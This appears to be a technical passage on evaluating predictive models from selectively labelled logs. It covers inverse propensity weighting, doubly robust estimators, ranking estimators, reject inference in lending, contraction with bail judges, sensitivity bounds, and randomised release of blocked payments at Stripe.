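The effective sample size equals the number of records if all the weights are the same, and falls as a few records come to dominate. Here it is 1,000² divided by about 3,737, or 268, although the log has 695 records. Even 268 slightly overstates the precision of the comparison, because the two models disagree most often about the people with the largest weights. If the models' errors are independent within each segment, the standard error of the lead rises from 1.7 points without weights to 3.9 with them. The weighted log would rank B first only about four times in five.

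Collecting more records helps once the weights have removed the selection error. With 10,000 applicants, a typical 95% interval for B's lead would run from 0.7 to 5.5 points.

### Normalising and clipping

If the lender happens to approve 36 applicants with short histories instead of 30, the weights add up to about 1,060 applicants instead of 1,000. Self-normalised weighting corrects for this by dividing by the total weight:

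Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, but it usually makes the estimate of one model's loss more stable. It needs the same conditions as IPS, except that only the relative sizes of the probabilities have to be right. It can't change which of two predictive models comes first on a given log, because both models' total weighted losses are divided by the same number.

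Clipping replaces any weight above a limit c with c. This reduces noise but brings back some of the selection error, so it is safe only if the cases with clipped weights have little influence on the comparison. In the lending example, those cases determine which model ranks first. A limit of 5 reduces the standard error of B's lead from 3.9 points to 2.2, but it reduces the expected lead by more, from 3.1 points to 0.85, so the chance of ranking B first drops from about 79% to 65%. With any limit below about 3.1, A's expected score is higher than B's. Clipping can therefore make each model's estimate more accurate while making the choice between models less reliable.

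### Predicting the missing losses

The direct method uses no weights. The analyst trains a model m̂ on the recorded cases to predict the loss from a case's features, then averages its predictions over everyone:

(1/N) × Σ m̂(xᵢ), summed over all N cases

The lender needs the features of rejected applicants for this. It also needs m̂ to be accurate for them, which requires outcomes to be missing at random and the pattern among approved applicants to hold for the rest. In the example, the analyst would apply A's recorded error rates of 10% and 40%, and B's of 12% and 25%, to all 1,000 applicants. This gives the same result as weighting because there are only two kinds of applicant. With dozens of features, m̂ has to generalise from similar rather than identical applicants, and the two methods can disagree.

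A model's loss is usually predicted from a predicted outcome. If η̂ is the predicted chance of default and f is a candidate's forecast, the expected squared error is η̂(1 − f)² + (1 − η̂)f², which is smallest when f equals η̂. A candidate therefore scores well for agreeing with the outcome model, and if a lender used Model A to supply η̂, no other candidate could score better than A.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method and uses weighted records to correct its mistakes:

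(1/N) × Σ [ m̂(xᵢ) + (Sᵢ/p̂ᵢ) × (ℓᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) ]

Here p̂ᵢ is the analyst's value for the selection probability. If m(x) is the true average loss for cases with features x, the bias of the estimate is the population average of

(1 − p/p̂) × (m̂ − m)

The bias is zero if either bracket is zero, so the analyst needs only one of the two models to be right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is the product of two small errors.

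Suppose the analyst estimates that applicants with short histories have a 20% chance of approval, when the true chance is 10%, and m̂ gives B a 10-point advantage among them, when the true advantage is 15. All estimates for the main segment are correct. B's true overall lead is 3.1 points. Weighting alone gives 0.85, the direct method 1.6 and the doubly robust estimator 2.35. But the doubly robust estimator is not always the most accurate of the three. If the analyst had estimated the chance of approval at 2.5%, the first bracket would be −3, and the doubly robust estimate would be off by 4.5 points, three times the direct method's error.

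Ulichney and Coston extend the doubly robust estimator to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the log. They fit the supporting models on one part of the data and calculate the estimate on another. They prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate supports ordinary confidence intervals even if those models improve fairly slowly as data is added. They tested the estimator on real intensive care patients with simulated outcomes and simulated gaps in the records. At the three hospitals with an unusual mix of patients, their estimator had the least bias of four methods, while weighting alone was clearly biased. The test measured how well each method estimated one model's error and didn't compare models.

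### Probabilities that are zero, wrong or incomplete

If the lender has a strict cut-off and never approves applicants with short histories, no weight can represent them. IPS in effect counts their losses as zero. Model A would win with 70 weighted errors against 84, and self-normalising would give error rates of 10% against 12%. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because all the remaining weights would be equal and it would be 665 out of 665. A better check is to add up the weights, which should come to roughly the number of applicants. Here the total would be 700, so 300 people are missing.

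The direct method would still produce a figure for the missing 300, but only by extending a pattern from the main segment. The doubly robust estimator would produce nearly the same figure, since the log has no short-history records to correct it with. In one of their simulations, Ulichney and Coston made outcomes less likely to be recorded in one tail of the population, and their estimator stayed unbiased. That can happen when the pattern elsewhere also holds where outcomes are missing, but a lender can't check this from its log.

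Wrong probabilities are a milder problem. If a case's selection probability is p but the analyst estimates it as p̂, the case counts p/p̂ times on average instead of once, and Schnabel and colleagues derive the bias from this ratio. In the lending example, A would come out ahead if the analyst estimated the short-history approval rate at more than 32%, over three times its true value. An analyst could easily make this mistake by leaving credit history out of the approval model, which would give everyone a probability near the overall rate of 69.5%.

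Schnabel and colleagues argue that estimated selection probabilities only need to be better than assuming the same probability for every case. In their tests, weighting was never less accurate than the unweighted average, even with very poor estimates. However, selection in their simulation depended only on the rating, and the model they used to estimate the probabilities correctly assumed this.

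Weighting can also fail when the probabilities look right. Suppose loan officers phone the applicants with short histories and approve the 10% who have steady jobs, but nobody records job status. Among those 30 people, both models err 25% of the time. The average approval rate is still 10%, so the weights are still 10, but they multiply an unrepresentative group. The weighted totals are 145 errors for A and 159 for B, so the lender picks A, the wrong model. When Ulichney and Coston simulated such a hidden factor, every estimator they tried became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The doubly robust estimator and simple weighting performed best when the factor was weak.

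A small random sample can help even if selection depends on the outcome itself. Schnabel and colleagues use Bayes' rule for ratings:

P(recorded | rating r) = P(rating r | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(rating r)

Suppose 6% of logged ratings are one-star, the log covers 5% of all user-item pairs, and half the ratings of randomly chosen items are one-star. The chance that the log includes a one-star opinion is then 0.06 × 0.05/0.5, or 0.6%. The first two figures come from the log, and the third comes from the random sample. An estimate based only on an item's popularity can't capture selection that depends on the rating. Jadidinejad and colleagues found that an estimate of this type did little to improve rankings. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes later methods that use a few ratings of randomly chosen items to adjust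 more detailed models of the selection probability.

### Weighting whole lists

In all these examples, the weights depend only on how the incumbent selected cases, so every candidate shares them. To estimate how much a new recommender would sell, a shop needs different weights for each candidate. If the old system shows an item with probability π₀ and the new one would show it with probability π₁, the weight is π₁/π₀. Each candidate then has its own effective sample size. Self-normalising divides each candidate's total by a different number, so it can change the ranking.

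The difficulty is that a recommender shows a list. With 100 products and six places, there are about 858 billion possible lists, and the old system will never have shown most of them. Researchers cope by making assumptions about how people read lists. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies*, compare three standard choices:

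| Assumption | Weight for the reward at position k | What the old system must sometimes show |
|---|---|---|
| None | π₁(whole list) / π₀(whole list) | Every list the new system might show |
| Users read from the top down | π₁(first k items) / π₀(first k items) | Every opening sequence the new system might show |
| Items don't affect one another | π₁(item at k) / π₀(item at k) | Every item in each position where the new system might put it |

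With the last assumption, the shop needs data on only 600 combinations of product and position. But the estimate is biased if the assumption is false, for instance if two similar phones compete for the same click.

A company can also plan for later comparisons when it sets π₀. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) find that showing mostly high-earning items makes the estimates less noisy but may leave too little data on items that a future system would choose.

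### Criteo's 39 live tests

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) is the main published check of these estimators against live results. It used 39 A/B tests from the advertising company Criteo, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. Criteo's system drew each list of products at random from known probabilities and logged the probability of the list it showed, so the weights did not have to be estimated.

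The weights were still unusable without clipping. In one test, the team calculated what limit on the weights would let them detect a 1% change in performance. The limit had to be below about 100 to keep the noise low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias in the worst case. They chose 100 and looked for better ways to make up for what clipping removes.

Clipping removes reward mainly from lists that the new system would show much more often than the old one, so it makes almost any new system look worse. Normalising reduces this bias, but it relies on those lists performing as well as the rest. Gilotte and colleagues use an invented shop to show how this can go wrong. A tenth of its visitors are registered customers, who are worth 10 each under the old system and 12 under the new one. Other visitors are worth 1 under both. The new system is therefore better, averaging 2.1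 per visitor against 1.9. But it changes recommendations mostly for registered customers, so clipping removes 30% of their weight and none of the other visitors' weight. The normalised estimate for the new system is then 1.8, which is below the old system's 1.9, so the shop would reject it.

Gilotte and colleagues therefore normalised separately within groups of visitors with similar expected value, much as a stratified test does, and then separately each time the system showed a list.

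| Estimator | Correlation with live change | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipped, normalised overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Clipped, normalised by visitor group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Clipped, normalised for each occasion | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

With the best estimator, Criteo would have live-tested most of the real improvements, which matters more to the company than avoiding a few wasted tests. But nearly half of the improvements the estimator predicted did not appear in live tests. Its correlation has an 80% interval of about 0.36 to 0.62, which overlaps the interval for the method above it in the table. Noise in the live results also lowers every correlation.

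The researchers left out the doubly robust estimator, which uses predicted click rates to reduce noise. When only about one advert in a thousand gets a click, even a good prediction of the click rate barely helps to predict any one click, so it hardly reduces the noise. They also didn't run an ordinary logged test, such as nDCG, on the same 39 pairs. The results show that careful normalising works better than plain clipping, but not that weighting picks better recommenders than the simpler tests it is meant to replace.

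### Rankings shown without randomness

Many companies always show the list that their system rates highest. Each displayed list then has a probability of 1 and every other list has a probability of 0, so all three kinds of weight in the earlier table break down. Tanaka and colleagues, in work from March 2026, get around this by using the randomness of users. Even if everyone sees the same list, some people click on the fourth item and others don't. For each item, the researchers replace the chance of showing it with the chance of a click on it:

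weight = P(click on the item under the new system) / P(click on the item under the old system)

They apply this weight to whatever follows the click, such as a purchase. The method requires that every item users might click under the new system had some chance of a click under the old one. It also assumes that once a user has clicked, the value of what follows doesn't depend on the rest of the list. A model trained on the log estimates the click probabilities, and it has to predict clicks for lists that nobody has seen.

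In simulations, the new estimator had a much lower error than the three standard ones. The researchers also checked how often each method correctly ranked a new system above the old one in 100 trials. The new estimator did best at every sample size. The standard ones were wrong every time, because they count everything the old system never showed as worthless and so always rank the old system higher. This comparison isn't decisive, because the new system was truly better in every trial, and a method that always ranked it higher would have scored 100%.

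The main simulation also had only six items, and every list showed all six. In another test, based on KuaiRec, each list held only six of ten videos, so some videos had no chance of a click. The estimator still had the lowest error but was noticeably biased. A real catalogue has thousands of items that a given user never sees, and user behaviour can't create overlap for those items.

### A benchmark with known answers

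*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studies a company that can treat only some of its customers, for example by making an offer to the 20% with the highest scores. Li creates artificial logs from five datasets and compares six estimators of how well a scoring rule would do. On the two datasets where Li could calculate the true value exactly, the typical error was 2.9% for the direct method, 3.0% for the doubly robust estimator, 4.2% for self-normalised weighting and 5.7% for IPS.

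The errors depended heavily on which rule had produced the log. Li counted an IPS estimate as a failure if it was typically off by more than 10%. When the old rule chose with little randomness, IPS failed in 8% of settings if that rule used the same scores as the new one, in 13% if it used a rival model's scores, and in 32% if it used unrelated scores. No weight could exceed 50 in these tests, so a few enormous weights can't explain the failures.

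Estimating the selection probabilities did the most damage. Across all settings, it raised the failure rate of IPS from 6% with the true probabilities to between 37% and 63%. The doubly robust estimator hardly changed. When Li used a crude outcome model on the dataset with the most complicated patterns, the direct method's error rose from 3.6% to 9.9%, while the doubly robust estimator's rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%.

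The effective sample size was a useful warning sign across logs from different systems. It was much less useful within a single log, where its typical correlation with the error was only −0.11, so a company can't use it to tell which of its candidate models it has misjudged. With a very poor model of the selection probabilities, it was misleading, because the logs with the largest effective sample sizes had the largest errors.

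Li also tested how often the estimators picked the best candidate when all candidates shared one log.

| Number of candidates | Scores behind the log | Direct method | IPS | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One candidate's | 68% | 57% | 33% |
| 3 | Unrelated | 66% | 61% | 33% |
| 6 or 7 | One candidate's | 34% | 32% | about 15% |
| 6 or 7 | Unrelated | 34% | 32% | about 15% |

IPS had about twice the error of the direct method on the exact datasets, but it was only slightly worse at choosing the best candidate. With more candidates, both methods chose wrongly about two times in three, and IPS's wrong choices performed slightly closer to the best candidate on average. Five datasets are too few to settle which method selects better. On three of them, Li also had to identify the best candidate with a noisy weighted estimate from a randomised trial, which may have favoured IPS.

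The benchmark also covers a mistake that no weighting can fix, which is evaluating a candidate on the same records used to train it. The candidate's choices then partly reflect chance patterns in those records. On the two exact datasets, this led the doubly robust estimator to overstate the candidate's value by 7% and 24%. Fitting only the outcome model on separate records made the overstatement worse. Li removed most of it by training the candidate itself on separate records.

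### Adverts with no logged probabilities

In a large advertising system, auctions, filters and business rules all affect which advert appears, and nobody records the probability of showing it. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta published in October, estimates the weights with a classifier. The classifier is trained on the adverts that the current system showed and those that each candidate would have shown to the same users, and it learns to predict which system chose each one. If it gives an advert a 60% chance of coming from a candidate and a 20% chance of coming from the current system, the candidate shows that advert to such users about three times as often, so the advert's weight is 3.

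They use these weights in IPS, in the doubly robust estimator, and to train the direct method's click model, so that the model concentrates on adverts the candidates would show. The table compares five methods in simulations where the candidates differed most from the current system, and on real traffic. That traffic came from an A/B test of the current system and five candidates, and the test supplied the true click rates.

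| Method | Picked the best, simulation | Picked the best, real traffic | Typical error in click rate, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 60% | 24% | 4.1% |
| Direct method | 67% | 36% | 14.1% |
| Direct method, weighted training | 81% | 40% | 11.6% |
| Doubly robust | 82% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, weighted training | 90% | 44% | 2.0% |

On real traffic, IPS estimated click rates far more accurately than the direct method, but it picked the best candidate hardly more often than the 20% expected from guessing. The candidates it picked had click rates averaging 0.8 percentage points below the best candidate's, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary direct method. The direct method's errors, unlike those of IPS, were probably similar for all the candidates and so largely cancelled out when the candidates were compared. The doubly robust estimators did well at both estimating click rates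 and choosing candidates.

The real-traffic percentages come from 50 random subsamples of a single A/B test, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on another set of candidates. The candidates were also nearly tied. With the weighted direct method, the estimated winner led the runner-up by only 0.15% on average, and their order switched in 24 of the 50 subsamples.

Malmir and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when a log is good enough. For each candidate, they estimate the share of its adverts that the current system would rarely or never show. If the click model is otherwise accurate, the loss from choosing the wrong candidate is at most about twice the largest of these shares. This limit is very cautious. In the simulations with the most overlap, the average share was 12%, which would allow a loss of 24 percentage points in click rate, but the average loss was below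 0.3 points for every method. A company that followed the rule strictly would run a live test for almost every comparison, as the researchers recommend for their five real candidates.

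## Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

Weighting can't make up for kinds of applicants a lender never approves, or for reasons that loan officers used in their decisions but didn't record. To compare two models in these situations, a lender needs more than its repayment records, usually an assumption about how the people it turned away would have repaid.

### Judging a challenger by the loans it would drop

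Kozodoi and colleagues introduced the kickout measure in a 2019 paper to show whether reject inference improves a scorecard. They train one scorecard on accepted borrowers alone and use it to select the safest applicants from a held-out group of accepted borrowers. They train a second scorecard that also uses inferred labels for some rejected applicants, add other rejected applicants to the held-out group, and select from it at the same acceptance rate. The second scorecard's selection leaves out some borrowers selected with the first.

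kickout = [K_B/p − K_G/(1 − p)] / [S_B/p]

K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good borrowers the new scorecard drops. S_B is the number of bad borrowers the original scorecard chose, and p is the share of its choices that were bad. The formula simplifies to the share of bad borrowers dropped minus the share of good borrowers dropped. It equals 1 if the new scorecard drops every bad borrower and no good ones, −1 if it does the opposite, and about 0 if it drops borrowers at random.

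The same arithmetic works for an incumbent and a challenger. In the earlier example, the incumbent approved 6,000 applicants and the challenger would drop 600 of them, including 90 who defaulted. If 480 of the 6,000 defaulted in total, the challenger would drop 18.8% of the defaulters (90 of 480) and 9.2% of the good payers (510 of 5,520), so its kickout would be about 0.095.

The reasoning is that replacing a defaulter with a rejected applicant can't add a default, and replacing a good payer can't remove one. This assumes that every default costs the lender the same and every repaid loan earns the same, so swapping one defaulter for another makes no difference. It also assumes that defaults are more common among rejected applicants than accepted ones, which is true if the incumbent does better than chance.

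Neither assumption covers how well the challenger picks the 600 new borrowers. Kickout is 0.095 whether 60 or 120 of them default. So it ranks challengers fairly only if they are about equally good at choosing among rejected applicants, which can't be measured from the log.

Kickout had a rank correlation of 0.41 with AUC on Kreditech's randomised sample, whereas AUC on accepted borrowers had no correlation with it. Choosing by kickout also produced a better scorecard on all three measures that Kozodoi and colleagues checked. But all 28 candidates were versions of self-learning with different settings, so they may have chosen similar rejected applicants. Kickout could do much worse at ranking a mixture of methods.

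### Filling in the missing outcomes

Bayesian evaluation, which Kozodoi and colleagues introduced in their later paper, has five steps:

1. Combine accepted and rejected applicants in one test set, in the proportions in which they apply.
2. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, called the prior. This can be the score the incumbent gave at the time.
3. Draw an outcome for each rejected applicant. Someone with a prior of 70% defaults in about 70% of draws.
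4. Calculate AUC, or any other measure, for the model on the whole test set.
5. Return to step 3 with new draws, and average the results until another round hardly changes the average.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is normally a starting belief that new data will correct. No new data arrive for rejected applicants, so the estimate of their outcomes is only as accurate as the prior.

The random draws aren't strictly necessary for the Brier score, because their average approaches the result of the direct method when the prior is used as the predicted chance of default. The draws are more useful for AUC, which compares pairs of people.

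Kozodoi and colleagues tested the method by training a scorecard on some of the accepted borrowers and estimating its performance in four ways. They compared each estimate with the scorecard's actual performance on the 1,967 randomly approved loans. The table gives the typical error. As before, the bad rate covers the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the scorecard rates safest.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate |
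|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted borrowers only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | Not available | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Bayesian evaluation was the most accurate on every measure, and reweighting was little better than ignoring the rejected applicants. The doubly robust estimator was off by nearly 12 percentage points on the bad rate, more than three times the error from using accepted borrowers alone. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt it for lending, and they say it did poorly partly because losses were hard to predict from more than 2,400 features. Lack of overlap may also have contributed, because the lender's approvals were fully automated. The estimator doesn't work for AUC because it needs a separate loss for each loan.

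### A good estimate can still favour the incumbent's choices

The table shows how close each estimate came to the truth, but a lender choosing a model needs to know which candidate is better. Like the direct method, Bayesian evaluation favours models that agree with its source of predicted outcomes. If the prior comes from the incumbent's scores, the evaluation favours models that agree with the incumbent.

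Suppose two challengers do equally well on approved borrowers, and each would add 100 people whom the incumbent rejected. The incumbent's scores predict that 30 of the first challenger's 100 would default and 40 of the second's. Bayesian evaluation will rank the first challenger higher, however many times the lender repeats the draws. But the incumbent may overestimate the risk of people with short credit histories. If the second challenger chose mostly such people, perhaps only 20 of its 100 would default, and it would be the better model.

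Even a small error could change the order of similar scorecards. Six of the ten training methods in the later paper had AUCs within about 0.006 of one another on the randomised sample, while the typical error of Bayesian evaluation was 0.011. An error that was the same for every scorecard would not affect their order, but an error that comes from the prior may differ between scorecards.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the method can guide a choice. The best of the ten scorecards added inferred labels in rounds and used Bayesian evaluation to decide when to stop. However, the largest part of its advantage came from removing unsuitable rejected applicants before labelling began.

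In their simulated lending market, Kozodoi and colleagues found that Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error in the bad rate from 20 percentage points to 9. They also tested how much a poor prior matters. With a perfect prior, the estimates were accurate at every acceptance rate. The researchers then damaged the prior by flipping some labels at random or shifting its overall level, and even a badly damaged prior gave better estimates than accepted borrowers alone. When they let a hidden feature override some approvals, the estimates became less accurate but remained more accurate than the doubly robust ones.

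These tests show that a rough prior is better than none for predicting a default rate. They provide less evidence about ranking, because random flips favour no particular challenger and a general shift leaves the order of the rejected applicants much the same. A prior that misjudges one type of applicant is more dangerous, because it gives an advantage to any challenger that makes the same mistake. A lender can look for this problem by repeating the comparison with a prior from another source, such as a credit bureau's score, since a change of winner would show that the result depends on the prior.

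In the simulations, Bayesian evaluation was accurate only if the test set resembled the full pool of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend using accepted and rejected applicants from the same period, in the right proportions. A lender that has kept all its approved applications but only some of the rejected ones would have to correct the proportions first.

### Decisions based on unrecorded information

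A judge at a bail hearing may notice signs of trouble in the defendant that are never recorded in the court's database. Outcomes are then missing not at random, and neither weighting nor ordinary imputation (filling in missing values) corrects for that. Shen and colleagues raise the same problem with coma patients, because doctors may decide whether to continue life support based partly on what they notice at the bedside.

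Economists have long handled unrecorded information by modelling selection and outcome together. Applied to lending, the method James Heckman published in 1979 estimates who gets a loan and who defaults, and allows unrecorded causes of the two to be correlated. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, training with this method worked better than their own approach once manual decisions had overridden the scorecard for more than 20% of applications, but it did badly when there were few overrides. On the microlender's real data, a standard version for yes-or-no outcomes had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.798 for a model that ignored rejected applicants. A version with a more flexible default model reached 0.803.

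*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a different approach, called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges.

1. Start with the more lenient judge, who releases 900 defendants. Of these, 180 fail to return for trial.
2. Rank those 900 by the model's predicted risk, and have the model detain the riskiest until its release rate matches the stricter judge's. That judge releases 700, so the model detains another 200.
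3. Count the failures among the 700 who remain. If 95 of the 200 would-be detainees failed to return, 85 failures remain.
4. Compare this with the stricter judge's record, say 105 failures among 700 releases.

With the same number of people in jail, 8.5% of all defendants fail under the model's choices, compared with 10.5% under the stricter judge's. The lenient judge released all 700 people in the model's group, so their outcomes are known. The court can compare two models by applying both to the same 900 defendants.

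*The Selective Labels Problem* applies contraction to data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. It reports that the method was useful for comparing human decisions with model predictions, even when unrecorded factors influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

### When contraction works

The most important condition is that the court assigns cases as if at random. The two judges' defendants are then alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. If the lenient judge mostly handled minor charges, the model's low failure rate might only reflect lower-risk defendants. A court can check only whether its judges' cases are alike in the characteristics its database records.

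The judges must also differ in how many people they release. A lender with one automated cut-off has no lenient decision-maker to start from. Even in court, contraction can't evaluate a model at a release rate above the most lenient judge's, which is 90% here.

The estimate can be noisy because it uses only one judge's cases. In the example, the 95% interval for the model's 2-point advantage runs from about −0.6 to 4.6 points. A court with hundreds of thousands of past cases would have the same problem if its most lenient judge had heard only 1,000 of them.

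Contraction also takes the lenient judge's 100 detentions as given, although the model might have released some of those people. Suppose the 700 defendants the model rates safest include 660 whom the lenient judge released, of whom 78 failed to return, and 40 whom that judge detained. The number of failures could then be anything from 78 to 118, a range that includes the stricter judge's 105. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, note that contraction gives a single value in the range of possible answers. Its figure of 85 describes a court where the model can only add to the lenient judge's detentions, and may not describe one where the model decides alone.

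*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods that use differences between decision-makers as largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that affects who gets released but is unrelated to defendants' unrecorded characteristics. The first condition requires judges to make systematically different decisions about defendants with the same recorded features, and random assignment ensures the second. The paper then works out when these conditions are enough to determine a model's error.

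Without further assumptions, an instrument usually gives a range. In the example, 18% of the lenient judge's defendants are known to have failed to return, and another 10% were jailed, so their outcomes are unknown. If the court had released everyone, between 18% and 28% would have failed to return. The stricter judge's cases give a much wider range, from 10.5% to 40.5%. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, both ranges describe the same population, and the court can use the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

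Hospitals can sometimes use a similar method without comparing individual doctors. Rambachan and colleagues mention research that uses the shift or day of the week when a patient arrives, which can affect whether the patient gets a test. Arrival time is a valid instrument only if patients who arrive at different times are equally sick, given their recorded features.

### Limits instead of a single estimate

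A lender without a suitable instrument can state how different it thinks rejected applicants might be, then check whether the same model wins throughout that range. Rambachan and colleagues developed a general method for this. Let μ(x) be the default rate among approved applicants with recorded features x. The lender assumes that the default rate among rejected applicants with the same features is between

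Γ₁ × μ(x) and Γ₂ × μ(x)

Setting both multipliers to 1 treats outcomes as missing at random. With Γ₁ = 1 and Γ₂ = 2, rejected applicants are at least as likely to default as similar approved ones, and at most twice as likely. If p(x) is the chance of approval, the default rate among all applicants with features x is at most

p(x) × μ(x) + (1 − p(x)) × Γ₂ × μ(x)

and the lower limit has Γ₁ in place of Γ₂. These limits on the default rate lead to limits on a model's error.

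Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants. Model A is wrong about 70 of the approved applicants and Model B about 80. The models agree about 240 of the 300 rejected applicants, so those people can't affect the comparison. For the other 60, A predicts repayment and B predicts default. Loan officers have approved some people with the same recorded features as these 60, and 40% of those people defaulted.

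If r is the default rate among the 60, A would make 60r errors on them and B would make 60(1 − r). Over all 1,000 applicants, A's errors minus B's are

(70 − 80) + 60r − 60(1 − r) = 120r − 70

B is therefore better if r is above about 58%. The table keeps Γ₁ at 1 and raises Γ₂.

| Γ₂ | Possible default rate among the 60 | A's errors minus B's | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −22 | A |
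| 1.25 | 40% to 50% | −22 to −10 | A |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −22 to +2 | Undecided |
| 2 | 40% to 80% | −22 to +26 | Undecided |

The models' ranking becomes uncertain when Γ₂ reaches about 1.46. If the lender is confident that its officers' unrecorded knowledge raises the default rate among rejected applicants by at most 25%, it can choose A. If it thinks the rate could be 50% higher, it can't tell which model is better. A precise-looking estimate from Bayesian evaluation would hide this uncertainty. The ranges in the table also leave out chance variation in the log, which would widen them.

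As Guerdan and colleagues found, separate limits for each model would be less informative, because they would include uncertainty about the 240 applicants on whom the models agree.

### How wide the limits are for a real bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to loans, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Some approved applicants never took a loan, perhaps because another bank had made a better offer. The bank's decisions therefore explain only some of the missing outcomes.

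One credit score trained on funded loans has an AUC of 0.637 if outcomes are missing at random. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, its AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. That range is much wider than the usual gap between competing scorecards.

The score's average squared error was 0.143 under the first assumption and ranged from 0.138 to 0.182 with Γ₂ at 2. The lower limit is below 0.143 because some forecasts were above 50%, and more defaults would reduce their error. These errors are oddly large for loans with a 2% default rate, since predicting 2% for everyone would give an error of about 0.02 among funded loans. The forecasts were probably far too high, or the test data contained an unusually large share of defaults. The figures therefore illustrate the method better than they describe a typical credit score.

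The study also compared the score's accuracy for people above and below the median income. If outcomes were missing at random, its squared error was 0.169 for the poorer group and 0.136 for the richer one. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap only when unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default, which Rambachan and colleagues call the breakdown level. A lender can also report a breakdown level when comparing two models, such as the 1.46 in the earlier example. People who disagree about how much the loan officers knew can then each judge whether the result is convincing.

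Other data can help set the limits. A lender might know whether rejected applicants defaulted on another bank's loan or on a credit card. Suppose 20% of rejected applicants of some type defaulted elsewhere, and that for similar approved applicants, the outcome elsewhere matches the outcome on the lender's own loan 90% of the time. If the same match rate holds for the rejected applicants, between 10% and 30% of them would have defaulted on the lender's loan. It might not hold if rejection itself pushed people into more expensive debt.

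If a strict cut-off means the lender has never approved anyone with features x, it doesn't know μ(x) and so can't apply the multipliers. It must either allow for any default rate from 0% to 100% or assume, as Valdrighi and colleagues do, that the rate changes only gradually between similar applicants.

### A challenger that wins whatever the missing outcomes are

A lender can sometimes choose a challenger without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) look for such a challenger by filling in every missing outcome with the incumbent's prediction. This makes the incumbent right about everyone whose outcome is unknown, which is the hardest case for any challenger. If a challenger still makes fewer errors, it would make fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes were.

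Suppose an incumbent model recommends refusing everyone of a certain type, but loan officers override it for 70 of 100 such applicants, and 55 of the 70 repay. The incumbent is wrong about at least 55 of the 100. A challenger that approves them all would be wrong about at most 45, counting the 15 who defaulted and the 30 with no recorded outcome. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the challenger is better even if all 30 would have defaulted. If only 45 of the 70 had repaid, the challenger could have been wrong about as many as 55, and it would have been impossible to tell from the log alone which model was better.

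A change of this kind is guaranteed to be an improvement only if recorded outcomes contradict the incumbent for more than half of all applicants of that type, including those without an outcome. This is impossible where officers rarely override a refusal.

Liu and colleagues set a stricter test than overall accuracy. Their challenger must make fewer errors in each of two groups, such as two ethnic groups, without widening the gap in approval rates between them. The gap is easy to calculate because it depends only on the decisions. When the incumbent fails the test, their method constructs a single challenger with the largest improvement in accuracy that it can guarantee for both groups. The proof requires some good and some bad recorded outcomes for every type of applicant, so it doesn't cover a lender with a strict cut-off. The October 2026 draft has no results on real data.

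An incumbent that passes the test isn't necessarily the best model. It passes if, for at least one possible set of missing outcomes, no challenger is better on all these counts, but the true outcomes may be quite different. In the example with 60 disputed applicants, filling in the missing outcomes with B's predictions gives A 130 errors and B 80, while using A's predictions gives A 70 and B 140. Either model would therefore pass as the incumbent, even if the other were much better.

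## Randomised samples and live tests

A lender that can't tell which of two models is right about 60 rejected applicants could lend to a few of them at random and see who repays. The same approach costs less with card payments, which are usually smaller than loans and whose outcomes are known sooner. Manapat explains the whole procedure in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about the online payments company Stripe.

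Stripe's fraud model scored every payment and blocked those with scores above 50. A year after launch, the company trained a new model in the same way on newer payments, and it did much worse in validation. Manapat doubts that fraudsters had changed their methods enough to explain the drop. The new data lacked the payments the old model had blocked. In the abstract for another version of the talk, Manapat adds that a model trained on such data will be biased towards the kinds of fraud the previous model missed.

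Stripe's solution was to let a small random share of high-scoring payments go through. In the simplest version, each payment scoring above 50 has a 5% chance of release. The system draws a random number to decide whether to block or release the payment, then logs the score, the chance of release, the model's original decision and the action taken. Each released payment counts as 20 payments, because about 19 others like it stayed blocked.

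| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated frauds in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

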